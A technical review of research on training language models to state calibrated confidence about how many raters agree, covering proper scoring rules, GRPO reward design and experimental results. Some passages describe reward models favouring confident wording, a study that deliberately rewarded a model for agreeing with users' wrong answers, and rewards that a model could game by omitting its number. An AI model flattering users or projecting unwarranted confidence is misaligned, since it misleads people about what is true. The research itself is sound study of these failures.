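The evaluation used 1,000 random items from each dataset and 200 disputed ones, where the minority view had between a third and a half of the votes. The random items were used to measure the average gap $|c-\hat p|$, the correlation between $c(1-c)$ and $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, and how well the model identified the majority label. The disputed items were used to measure only the gap. Asking the model for a percentage gave better results than counting ten sampled verdicts in over 90% of comparisons on both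 the gap and the correlation, so the main results use stated percentages.

On disputed items, the R1 models came closer to the human split than the RLHF models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Adding a chain of thought to the RLHF models reduced the gap in 70% of comparisons. Both results were statistically significant. The average gaps for prompts without worked examples were:

| Disputed items | RLHF, direct answer | RLHF, chain of thought | R1 series |
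|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The R1 models were about 0.02 to 0.05 further from the human share than the RLHF models with a chain of thought. But on four of the five datasets, the R1 models did better than the RLHF models that answered directly, so reasoning in general isn't the problem. All the models' distances from the human share are large for items like these. The share always lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so always answering 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.17.

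Results on the random items, where people mostly agree, were mixed. The R1 models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons, a significant lead, but they were worse at identifying the majority label and no better at telling which items people would dispute. Making them reason for longer rarely helped.

To look for a reason, Ni and colleagues read 40 hate speech and emotion items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, had made different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's considered how people from different backgrounds might react. They suggest that training on mathematics and code encourages R1's approach. That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. The smaller R1 models were trained to imitate R1's written reasoning and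 did not go through RLVR themselves.

Two small language models were also trained directly on human vote shares, with squared error as the loss. On hate speech, one reached a correlation of 0.55 with human uncertainty, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. On disputed chatbot preferences, the better small model had a gap of 0.09, half that of the best large model. But its correlation on random items from that dataset was almost zero, so it had probably learned to give a middling number for every item.

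DeepSeek-R1 looks much better calibrated when there is a right answer. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to pick the correct answer in 350 difficult pairs and state their confidence. R1 was right 77% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 50% of the time and had an ECE of 0.36. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, both models were on average between 85% and 90% confident, and R1 was better calibrated mainly because it was right more often. Greater capability can't close a gap with human agreement this way, because if 70% of raters prefer answer B, that share is the same however capable the model is.

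### Approval can reward confident wording

In RLHF, developers train a reward model on pairs of responses to give the higher score to the one people chose. If the reward model scores confident-sounding responses above hesitant ones of the same quality, the language model can raise its reward by sounding more confident.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for this bias in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of responses from a benchmark, each with a better "chosen" response and a worse "rejected" one, and added a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to the end of each response.

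ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, scored the high-confidence version of the same chosen response higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence version higher 89 times. It also favored high confidence on the rejected responses, by 2,598 to 374, although high confidence might be appropriate only for good responses. With low confidence on the chosen response and high confidence on the rejected one, ArmoRM scored the chosen response higher in only 41% of pairs, down from 92% without any confidence scores. A second model, Tulu 2, had a weaker bias, favoring high confidence on rejected responses by 1,755 to 1,222.

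This is direct evidence about reward models, not people. Preference data rarely includes explicit confidence scores, so the reward models were probably generalising from the tone of the responses people chose.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, both for PPO, GRPO's predecessor:

- **PPO-M** retrains the reward model. For each chosen response, it learns to score the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one, and for each rejected response it learns the reverse.
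- **PPO-C** keeps the reward model and changes how the reward is calculated. It removes the confidence from the response, gets a score $s$ for what remains, and compares $s$ with a running average of past scores, $\bar s$. With $c$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$r=s+2(s-\bar s)(c-0.5).$$

Stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward of a response that scores 1 point above average and subtracts 0.8 from the reward of one that scores 1 point below.

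The researchers trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, both small and now old models, and tested them on six sets of questions with right answers. The table gives the ECE for Llama3-8B when it reasoned before answering. The third column shows plain PPO with some training prompts that ask for a confidence score, so the uncorrected reward model scores the stated confidence.

| Test | Before RLHF | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
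|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Science questions | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Common sense | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Counting objects | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Across both models, with and without reasoning, PPO-C had a lower ECE than plain PPO in all 24 comparisons and PPO-M did in 23, at similar accuracy. But much of the overconfidence remained after either correction. Without reasoning, Llama3-8B answered about one in ten mathematics questions correctly, and its ECE was still at least 0.80 with either method.

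The evidence that RLHF itself worsens calibration is weaker than the paper suggests. Plain PPO raised the ECE above its pre-RLHF level in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, partly because it often made the models more accurate. When the training data included confidence prompts, the ECE rose in 15. One would expect this difference if the harm comes from having a biased reward model score the stated confidence.

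Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C gives the model an incentive to state an intermediate confidence such as 0.7. PPO-M only trains the reward model when to score high confidence above low confidence. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence $c$, so it is always highest at $c = 1$ for an above-average response and at $c = 0$ for a below-average one.

### What later work found

Newer reward models still penalise hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. The researchers reduced the bias by finding the direction in each model's activations that corresponds to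 hedging and removing it.

But a biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident chatbot. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the same five reward models. The Llama model's stated confidence stayed at its starting level. It rose only when they added a penalty for long responses, which also lowered accuracy on open-ended trivia questions. According to the researchers, length and confidence both influence the reward model's score, so when longer responses no longer increased the reward, training increased confidence instead.

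The wording of a recent chatbot's answer is still a weak guide to whether the answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong, but 40% of their unhedged answers were wrong. These figures come from finished models, so they don't show which part of training is responsible.

### Rewarding flattery and confident words with GRPO

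Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to reward a model deliberately for agreeing with the user and sounding sure. Each training prompt gave a trivia question along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The reward had two parts:

$$r=r_{\text{agree}}+\min\left(\frac{k}{11},\,0.5\right).$$

Here $r_{\text{agree}}$ is +1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for disagreeing and +0.2 for anything else, and $k$ is the number of confident expressions in the response, from a list of 11 that includes "definitely", "absolutely" and "no doubt". A response that agreed with the wrong answer and used three of these expressions would earn about 1.27.

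Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B for 750 steps with $G=4$, then tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a version trained on correct trivia answers. Neither difference was statistically significant ($p=0.38$ and $p=0.41$), so the experiment did not demonstrate the calibration collapse described in the paper's title.

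The result doesn't rule out harm either. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sampled prompts, so training had to overcome a strong tendency. The test questions contained no user opinion to agree with. Sahoo measured confidence from token probabilities, so the result is not direct evidence about stated confidence. Seven of the 11 confident expressions, including "yes" and "exactly", also counted as signs of agreement, so even a clear result could not have separated the effect of flattery from the effect of confident wording.

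### Rewarding agreement or rewarding accurate reports of it

A developer can use human votes in a reward in two ways. One is to reward responses that people agree with. The votes then measure the quality of a response, and training pushes the model toward responses that win more votes. The other is to reward the model for accurately stating how many people agree, so the votes are what it has to predict.

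The table compares the two on the basil item. $c$ is the model's stated probability that a rater prefers B, and any value of $c$ above 0.5 counts as siding with B.

| Stated confidence $c$ | Expected reward for siding with the rater | Expected Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Both columns use the same ten votes. The reward for siding with the rater is higher for numbers above 0.5 than for numbers below it, but makes no other distinction between them. Adding a bonus for sounding sure would give 0.95 the highest reward. The Brier reward is highest at 0.7.

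To get the second kind of reward, a developer has to compare the stated number with people's votes on A and B. If people, or a reward model trained on their preferences, rated the forecast itself, the problem with approval would return. A cook who prefers A might dislike being told that 70% of people prefer B, and other raters might give 0.7 a lower rating because it sounds unsure.

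## Which rewards make the true agreement rate the best number to state?

The Brier reward makes the true agreement rate the best number to state, but some other reasonable-looking rewards do not. Here, the model forecasts a fixed event, that a rater prefers B, and each label $y$ comes from one rater drawn from the target population.

A reward is proper if no number has a better expected score than the true agreement rate, and strictly proper if every other number has a worse one. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to score forecasts in a way that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

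### The Brier reward

It is easiest to start with the form $-(c-y)^2$. A share $p$ of raters give $y=1$ and the rest give $y=0$, so the expected reward is

$$-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2.$$

The slope of the expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(p-c)$, which is positive when $c<p$ and negative when $c>p$, so the only peak is at $c=p$. The developer doesn't need to know $p$, because each reward can be computed from one rater's label.

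On the basil item, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of −0.21. Stating 1 gives −0.30, because the reward is 0 for each of the seven raters who prefer B and −1 for each of the other three. In general, stating $c$ when the true agreement rate is $p$ gives an average reward $(c-p)^2$ lower than stating $p$, so 0.6 and 0.8 both lower it by 0.01.

Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which stated confidence has the highest expected reward, so $1-(c-y)^2$ has the same best number as $-(c-y)^2$.

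### The log reward

The log reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred, or $\ln c$ when $y=1$ and $\ln(1-c)$ when $y=0$. The expected reward and its slope are

$$p\ln c+(1-p)\ln(1-c),\qquad \frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{1-c}.$$

The slope is zero when $p(1-c)=(1-p)c$, which means $c=p$. The slope keeps falling as $c$ rises, so this is again the only peak. On the basil item, the expected reward is −0.61 for stating 0.7, −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.93 for 0.95. For stating 1 it is minus infinity, because some raters prefer A.

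Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, were among the first to train a model's stated confidence with this reward. They used PPO on factual questions, where $p$ is the chance that the model's answer is correct rather than a share of raters. The model answered the question, then stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10 in a separate step, and only that second step was rewarded. The answer was already fixed by then, so the model was forecasting a fixed event and the derivation above applies.

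Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used the log reward less directly in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. Their model wrote a paragraph, a second model used it to assign probabilities to the answers to a related question, and the reward was the log of the probability assigned to the right answer.

### Why absolute error teaches certainty

A developer might prefer the simpler reward $-|c-y|$. Its expected value is

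$$-p(1-c)-(1-p)c=-p+(2p-1)c,$$

which is a straight line in $c$. If most raters prefer B, the line rises all the way to $c=1$. If most prefer A, it is highest at $c=0$. The table gives expected rewards on the basil item.

| Stated confidence | Brier, $-(c-y)^2$ | Log | Absolute error, $-\lvert c-y\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 0.95 | −0.27 | −0.93 | −0.32 |
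| 1 | −0.30 | −∞ | −0.30 |

*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that a forecaster who responds optimally to absolute error is in effect scored only on whether the verdict was right. The expected value of $1-|c-y|$ on the basil item is $0.3+0.4c$. The reward for picking the accepted answer had the same formula, with the probability of picking B in place of $c$.

Other exponents also give the wrong number. With the reward $-|c-y|^{\alpha}$ and $\alpha>1$, the best number satisfies

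$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

which matches a result that Brehmer and Gneiting derive for a related score. At $p=0.7$, an exponent of 1.5 makes 0.84 the best number and an exponent of 3 makes it 0.60. Only the square gives 0.7. A developer who had used 1.5 could still convert the model's numbers back to agreement rates. After training on absolute error, the best number is 1 whether 55% or 95% of raters prefer B, so there is nothing left to convert.

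Absolute error works when the label is a precise estimate of the agreement rate $p$, because $-|c-p|$ peaks at $c=p$. With an averaged label $\hat p$, the best number to state is the median of the distribution of $\hat p$. For the basil item and ten raters, that median is 0.7. But if 95% of raters prefer B, a panel of ten is unanimous 60% of the time, so the median is 1 and the model again learns to state certainty. With a hundred raters, the median is always within 0.01 of $p$.

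Ma and colleagues used the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy as the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. Smoothing should weaken the incentive to state extreme confidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee that calibrated confidence earns the highest expected reward.

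### Brier or log?

The true agreement rate is the best number to state under both proper rewards, Brier and log, but their penalties for other numbers differ. Suppose the model favours B and the rater prefers A. The Brier penalty is 0.90 for a stated confidence of 0.95 and just under 1 for 0.999. The log penalty is 3.0 for 0.95 and 6.9 for 0.999, and it grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that stated confidences often cluster near 0.95 or 1.00, where the two penalties differ most.

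The Brier and log rewards can therefore rank two imperfect forecasts differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress. If 90% of raters prefer B, a model that states 0.99 loses 0.008 in expected Brier reward compared with stating 0.90, and one that states 0.78 loses 0.014. Under the log reward, stating 0.99 loses 0.144 and stating 0.78 loses 0.050. A small model that can't match every agreement rate would state more cautious numbers if it trained on the log reward than if it trained on the Brier reward.

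A single extreme response can also dominate a GRPO group. Suppose four responses to the basil item state 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.999, and the rater preferred A. Their advantages, without dividing by the standard deviation, are:

| Stated confidence | Brier advantage | Log advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.27 | +1.74 |
| 0.6 | +0.16 | +1.51 |
| 0.7 | +0.03 | +1.23 |
| 0.999 | −0.47 | −4.48 |

Under the log reward, the extreme response of 0.999 lowers the group mean so much that 0.7 is reinforced 70% as strongly as 0.5, compared with 13% under the Brier reward. The log reward therefore mostly trains the model to avoid 0.999 in this group, and does little to teach it which of the other numbers is better. Li and colleagues, whose models did better with the Brier reward, suggest that the log reward's heavy penalties made training less stable.

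The Brier reward is a better default than the log reward for human agreement, because tiny probabilities seldom matter there. A moderation platform that removes comments at 0.9 and above treats 0.99 and 0.999 the same, and telling them apart on one comment would take thousands of raters. The log reward makes more sense when tiny probabilities do matter, as with rare but disastrous errors.

Some proper rewards are bounded but asymmetric. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* includes Beta(2,4), under which stating 0 for an event that happens is penalised twice as heavily as stating 1 for an event that doesn't. Such a reward might suit a forecast of whether an agent will succeed at its task. On the basil item, it would penalise certainty about A more heavily than certainty about B, even though the letters are assigned to the answers arbitrarily.

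### Clipping and rounding

Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, developers clip $c$ to the range from $\epsilon$ to $1-\epsilon$ before computing the log reward. Li et al. and Bani-Harouni et al. both set $\epsilon=0.001$, which caps the penalty at 6.9. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* sets $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, which caps it at 13.8. All numbers above $1-\epsilon$ earn the same reward, so with $\epsilon=0.001$ the model has no incentive to distinguish 0.9995 from 1. Bani-Harouni et al. consider this effect minor, and it is negligible for agreement rates estimated from ten or even a hundred raters.

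The clipping has to apply at both ends. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They analyse a log reward that raises the probability of the observed outcome to at least $\epsilon$ but doesn't cap it at $1-\epsilon$. With this reward, a model that states 1 gets the full reward when the rater prefers B and loses only a limited amount otherwise. They prove that stating 1 earns a higher expected reward than stating the true agreement rate when the minority share is below $\epsilon$.

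The affected range is somewhat wider. With $\epsilon=0.001$, stating 1 is best whenever more than about 99.7% of raters agree, which hardly matters. But a developer who chose a floor of 0.05 to soften the penalties would train the model to state 1 on every item with more than about 87% agreement. Clipping at both ends with $\epsilon=0.05$ would leave the best number unchanged up to 95% agreement.

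Rounding can also change the best number to state. If the model can state only certain values, such as tenths, the true rate may not be available. Tan and colleagues prove that, for a class of proper rewards, the best choice is then one of the two available values on either side of the true rate, and which one depends on the reward. If 96% of raters prefer B and the choice is between 0.9 and 1, the Brier reward favours 1, the nearer value, while the log reward with $\epsilon=0.001$ favours 0.9. Letting the model write two decimal places makes the difference unimportant.

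### More than two options

Raters may also be able to call the two answers equally good. The model then states a probability $c_k$ for each of $K$ options. Write $y_k=1$ for the option the rater chose, $y_k=0$ for the others, and $p_k$ for the share of raters who choose option $k$. The Brier reward becomes a sum:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(c_k-y_k)^2,\qquad \text{with expected value}\quad -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[(c_k-p_k)^2+p_k(1-p_k)\bigr].$$

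Only the first term depends on what the model states, and it is zero when every $c_k$ equals $p_k$. Ye and colleagues, who trained with this reward, note that it stays strictly proper even when some options have zero probability.

If 60% of raters prefer B, 30% prefer A and 10% see a tie, stating those shares earns −0.54 on average, while stating 100% for B earns −0.80. With two options, the sum is twice the reward used so far.

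The log reward extends more simply, as the log of the probability the model gave to the option the rater chose. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a proof that every proper reward that depends only on this probability is equivalent to the log reward. The Brier reward also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other options.

If the stated numbers don't have to sum to 1, a model can always get the highest log reward by writing 1 for every option. Band and colleagues faced this problem because their second model scored each possible answer separately. They subtracted $\lambda\,|1-\sum_k c_k|$ from the reward and proved that any $\lambda>1$ makes it strictly proper again. The Brier reward doesn't need this correction, because the expected value of each term in its sum is highest when $c_k=p_k$.

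For ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, the order of the options matters too. If the rater gives a 4, the Brier reward penalises a model that is certain of 5 as much as one that is certain of 1. One remedy is to apply the Brier reward to the probabilities of "at most 1", "at most 2" and so on, then add up the results. The model that is certain of 5 then loses 1 point, and the one that is certain of 1 loses 3. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the same construction for outcomes on a continuous scale, where forecasters call it the continuous ranked probability score. Li and colleagues suggest extending their method to rewards for more than two options but leave the experiments to future work.

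### Responses with no readable number

Sometimes the scoring program can't read a number from the model's response. If the reward is $-(c-y)^2$ and these failures score 0, the model does best by always failing, because no number can score above 0. Stating the true rate of 0.7 on the basil item, for example, scores −0.21 on average. Using $1-(c-y)^2$ and still giving failures 0 fixes this. Stating the true rate then scores at least 0.75 on average, whatever $p$ is, and no readable number scores below 0.

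Suppose a group contains three forecasts and one failure, and the rater preferred B. The table shows the advantages, again calculated without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Response | Advantage with $-(c-y)^2$ | Advantage with $1-(c-y)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.16 | +0.09 |
| 0.7 | −0.00 | +0.25 |
| 0.95 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| No number | +0.09 | −0.66 |

The added 1 has no effect in a group where every response contains a number, because it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. If a response has no number, the added 1 determines whether training reinforces or discourages that response.

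With three or more options, the sum of squares can reach 2, so a confident forecast can score −1 under $1-\sum_k(c_k-y_k)^2$, which is lower than the 0 given for a failure. Halving the sum restores the range from 0 to 1.

Log rewards are never positive, so a failure needs a negative score. Li and colleagues give failures $\ln\epsilon$, about −6.9, which is also the worst score a readable number can get. Bani-Harouni and colleagues rescale the log reward to run from −1 to 1 and give failures −3.

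Ye and colleagues instead add a separate penalty for bad formatting, which depends partly on whether the probabilities are numeric and sum to between 0.95 and 1.05. They prove that the penalty leaves the best forecast unchanged if some optimal policy passes all the format checks. The penalty can still affect training. In the right-hand column above, even the 0.5 response gets a positive advantage because the format failure lowered the group's mean reward. While failures are common, much of the training signal is therefore about format rather than agreement. Tan and colleagues blame frequent formatting errors for the one combination of model and dataset that departed from their predicted pattern of over- and underconfidence.

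### From the best number to a trained model

Li and colleagues prove that any language model policy with the highest possible expected reward under one of their two rewards states the true agreement rate on almost every prompt, or, with the clipped log reward, that rate clipped to between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. The proof accounts for the model's random sampling and its failures. It assumes that, for every prompt, the model can always write any given value as one readable number.

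For the Brier reward, the proof comes down to one formula. Let $s$ be the probability that a response to a given prompt contains a readable number, and let $\bar c$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the numbers the model writes there. The expected reward is

$$s\,\bigl[\,1-p(1-p)-(\bar c-p)^2-v\,\bigr].$$

The expected reward is highest when the model always writes a number ($s=1$) and its numbers average to the true agreement rate ($\bar c=p$) without varying ($v=0$). On the basil item, a model that writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half has the right average but still loses 0.01 of expected reward because its numbers vary.

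The assumption is strong because it requires the model to tell apart any two prompts with different agreement rates. Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's lost reward into an information gap, from lacking relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, from stating the wrong number given the evidence it has. Suppose the agreement rate is 0.9 on half the items and 0.5 on the rest, and the model can't tell which is which. The best it can do is state 0.7 for every item, which loses 0.04 per item to the information gap. Stating 0.8 would lose another 0.01 to the reporting gap. A proper reward can make 0.7 the best number for this model to state, but it can't give the model the evidence it needs to tell the two groups apart.

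The result also applies to the average over all prompts and raters, not to the training set. With one label per prompt, the policy that scores highest on the training set memorises the labels and states 0 or 1 each time. Li and colleagues went through their data only once, which gave their model little chance to memorise the labels.

Their training objective also included GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, with strength $\beta=0.01$, which the proof leaves out. On the basil item, the expected Brier reward is 0.01 higher for 0.7 than for 0.8. If rewards aren't rescaled, the ideal policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of 0.7 over 0.8 by $e^{0.01/0.01}=e$, or about 2.7. So if the reference model writes 0.8 five times as often as 0.7, the ideal trained model still writes 0.8 almost twice as often.

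Training also may not reach the optimum. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own analysis, which identifies what maximises the reward but not where training converges.

Band and colleagues note that a model that stops short of the optimum may not be calibrated. In the earlier example with agreement rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a model that always states 0.5 has an expected calibration error of zero, but its expected Brier reward is 0.16 below the optimum. A model that states 0.95 and 0.05 is only 0.0025 below the optimum, but its calibration error is 0.05. Training can therefore raise the reward while worsening calibration.

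The reward signal is also weak near the peak. On items like the basil one, stating 0.7 earns an average of 0.0025 more reward than stating 0.75, but the difference on a single label is +0.0725 or −0.0275, depending on whether the rater agrees. It would take about 1,300 labels for the average difference to be two standard errors above zero. Comparing 0.7 with 0.95 would take only about 54, so training can correct severe overconfidence with far fewer labels than it needs to distinguish 0.7 from 0.75.

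## Has this been tried, and how well did it work?

A proper reward makes the true agreement rate the best number to state, but only an experiment can show how close GRPO brings a model to it. Li and colleagues ran the closest direct test. GRPO with the Brier reward clearly beat the untrained models and, by a smaller margin, temperature scaling, which needs much less compute. But the votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the test mostly shows how well a small model can learn to predict a larger model's votes. No published study appears to have used GRPO to train stated confidence on items that many people have labelled.

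### The same number of votes, collected two ways

The items came from JudgeLM, a collection of user instructions with answers from 11 open chatbots such as Alpaca and Vicuna. For GRPO, Li and colleagues collected one vote on each of 50,000 prompts. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts and trained the model to write the average, such as 0.7. Each method used 50,000 votes in total. They also added a copy of every pair with the two answers swapped and the label flipped. The test set had another 1,000 prompts with ten votes each.

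For each vote, Gemini played one of seven personas, picked at random. The "everyday user" was four times as likely to be picked as each of the others, who included a champion of concision, a safety advocate and an academic who values depth. The agreement rate in this study is therefore the share of Gemini's verdicts under this mix of personas. Picking the champion of concision more often would change the target on any pair where one answer is much longer. As an earlier section showed, models' votes also predict human votes poorly on contested items.

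The two trained models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, were small and date from 2024. The researchers compared them with untrained versions, which they prompted for a confidence with or without written reasoning, and with several corrections to the untrained models' token probabilities. The best of these corrections on squared error was temperature scaling. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the model's raw scores for the tokens "A" and "B", the corrected confidence is

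$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_B-z_A)/T}}.$$

The developer chooses the single constant $T$ that gives the best log score on a held-out set of labelled items. Suppose the raw scores on the basil item differ by 3. Without correction ($T=1$) the confidence is 0.95, and with $T=3.5$ it is 0.70. But every other item with the same difference also gets 0.70, even if 95% of raters prefer B. The correction also can't move a confidence across 0.5, so it never changes which answer the model favours.

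### Results on Gemini's votes

In the table, squared error is the mean of $(c-\hat p)^2$, and agreement is how often the model's verdict matched the majority of the ten votes.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | ECE | Agreement | Qwen: squared error | ECE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1255 | 0.1183 | 77.7% | 0.1823 | 0.1846 | 67.2% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.1065 | 0.0869 | 78.9% | 0.1571 | 0.1693 | 72.4% |
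| Temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 80.7% | 0.1173 | 0.1529 | 74.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 83.1% | 0.1143 | 0.1341 | 82.6% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 0.1033 | 0.1111 | 82.1% | 0.1033 | 0.1095 | 81.2% |
| GRPO, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 87.1% | 0.0893 | 0.1015 | 85.8% |
| GRPO, log reward | 0.0934 | 0.1141 | 85.5% | 0.1192 | 0.1472 | 82.4% |

GRPO with the Brier reward had the lowest squared error on both Qwen and Gemma. The largest reduction Li and colleagues report, 51%, is relative to Qwen's stated confidence before GRPO training. Compared with temperature scaling, the error was 24% lower on Qwen and 9% lower on Gemma.

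Much of this gain probably comes from better verdicts. If 90% of the votes favour B and the untrained model writes 0.1 for B, temperature scaling can raise that number to 0.5 at most, while GRPO can teach the model to favour B. Agreement with the majority was about 6 percentage points higher with GRPO than with temperature scaling on Gemma, and 12 points higher on Qwen. The squared error also fell more on Qwen than on Gemma.

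On Gemma, temperature scaling and prompted reasoning both had a slightly lower ECE than GRPO. Differences of 0.005 or less are too small to rank methods on 1,000 items. ECE was also measured against majority labels, which penalises accurate forecasts of divided votes. Still, these results provide no evidence that GRPO calibrated Gemma better than prompting it to reason did.

The remaining error is large. Sampling error in ten votes adds at most 0.025 to the mean squared error, so the Brier-trained Gemma's estimates typically differed from the true share of Gemini's verdicts by 0.23 to 0.28, and Qwen's by 0.25 to 0.30. Errors of that size would often put comments on the wrong side of a moderation cut-off at 0.9.

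With the log reward, GRPO did worse than temperature scaling on squared error for both models. Whether GRPO was worth using therefore depended on the reward, even though in theory the same answer is best under both rewards.

The paper prints some of the models' outputs. These four are from the test set, the first two by Gemma and the last two by Qwen:

| Item | Share of votes for B | Untrained, with reasoning | Supervised, with reasoning | GRPO, Brier | GRPO, log |
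|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A haiku about spring | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Key points of a text on polytopes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| What is an anemone? | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| How to treat a rash | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

On the anemone item, the Brier-trained model wrote 0.99, although only seven of ten votes were for B. On the rash item, where the votes were evenly split, the log-trained model wrote 0.00. That answer gets an average log reward of about −3.5, while 0.5 would get −0.7. The four examples look more like confident verdicts than forecasts of a vote, but four are too few to establish a pattern.

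The F1 scores, which average performance over three outcomes (A wins, B wins, tie) with equal weight, suggest the same. The Brier-trained Gemma scored 0.59, about what a model would get by scoring 0.88 on each kind of win and zero on ties, so it seems to have almost never correctly predicted a tie. Li and colleagues don't report the correlation between $c$ and $\hat p$, which would show how well the models distinguished divided items from clear ones. They also didn't try rescaling the trained models' numbers, an easy way to find out how much of the remaining error is overconfidence.

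The paper doesn't report the distribution of the trained models' stated confidence, so the models could have been nearly certain almost every time, as Bereket and Leskovec's results with standard GRPO might lead one to expect. The paper prints six outputs from Brier-trained models, and five of them give a confidence of 0.98 or 0.99.

### Position bias

Model judges often favour an answer because of its position. To measure this, Li and colleagues ran every test pair in both orders. If the model gives B a 0.7 chance in the original order, it should give A a 0.3 chance when the order is reversed, so the two numbers should sum to 1. If it gives 0.8 and 0.5 instead, the sum is off by 0.3.

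Untrained Qwen kept the same verdict in both orders only 50% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 0.35 on average. After GRPO with the Brier reward, it kept its verdict 90% of the time, and its average error fell to 0.10. Gemma's consistency rose from 73% to 89%, and its average error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Temperature scaling reduced the average error to 0.20 for Qwen and 0.12 for Gemma by pulling all the confidence values towards 0.5, but it did not change the inconsistent verdicts.

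This is probably the study's most convincing result, because it doesn't depend on whether Gemini's votes match human votes. However, the swapped copies in the training data teach this symmetry directly, and supervised fine-tuning raised consistency to about 83% on both models. A developer with enough compute for two passes can also remove the bias from any model by averaging its forecasts from the two orders.

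Judging by the misses, the Brier-trained models may have almost always written numbers close to 0 or 1. For both models, the average miss was 0.10, nearly the same as the share of pairs on which the verdict changed (10% or 11%). Numbers close to 0 or 1 would explain the match, because the miss would be nearly 1 when the verdict changed and nearly 0 when it didn't.

### Tests against people

Li and colleagues tested their models against human judgements using PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs of responses. Three people judged each pair. The Brier-trained Gemma matched the human majority on 73.2% of the pairs and Qwen on 73.0%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4 and 65.1% for JudgeLM-7B, an earlier model trained as a judge.

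These figures measure the model's verdicts, not its stated confidence. A model that wrote 0.51 on every item where B won would score the same as one that wrote 0.99. The researchers didn't compare the stated numbers with the three votes, though they could have, since even small panels give a fair estimate of average error over enough items.

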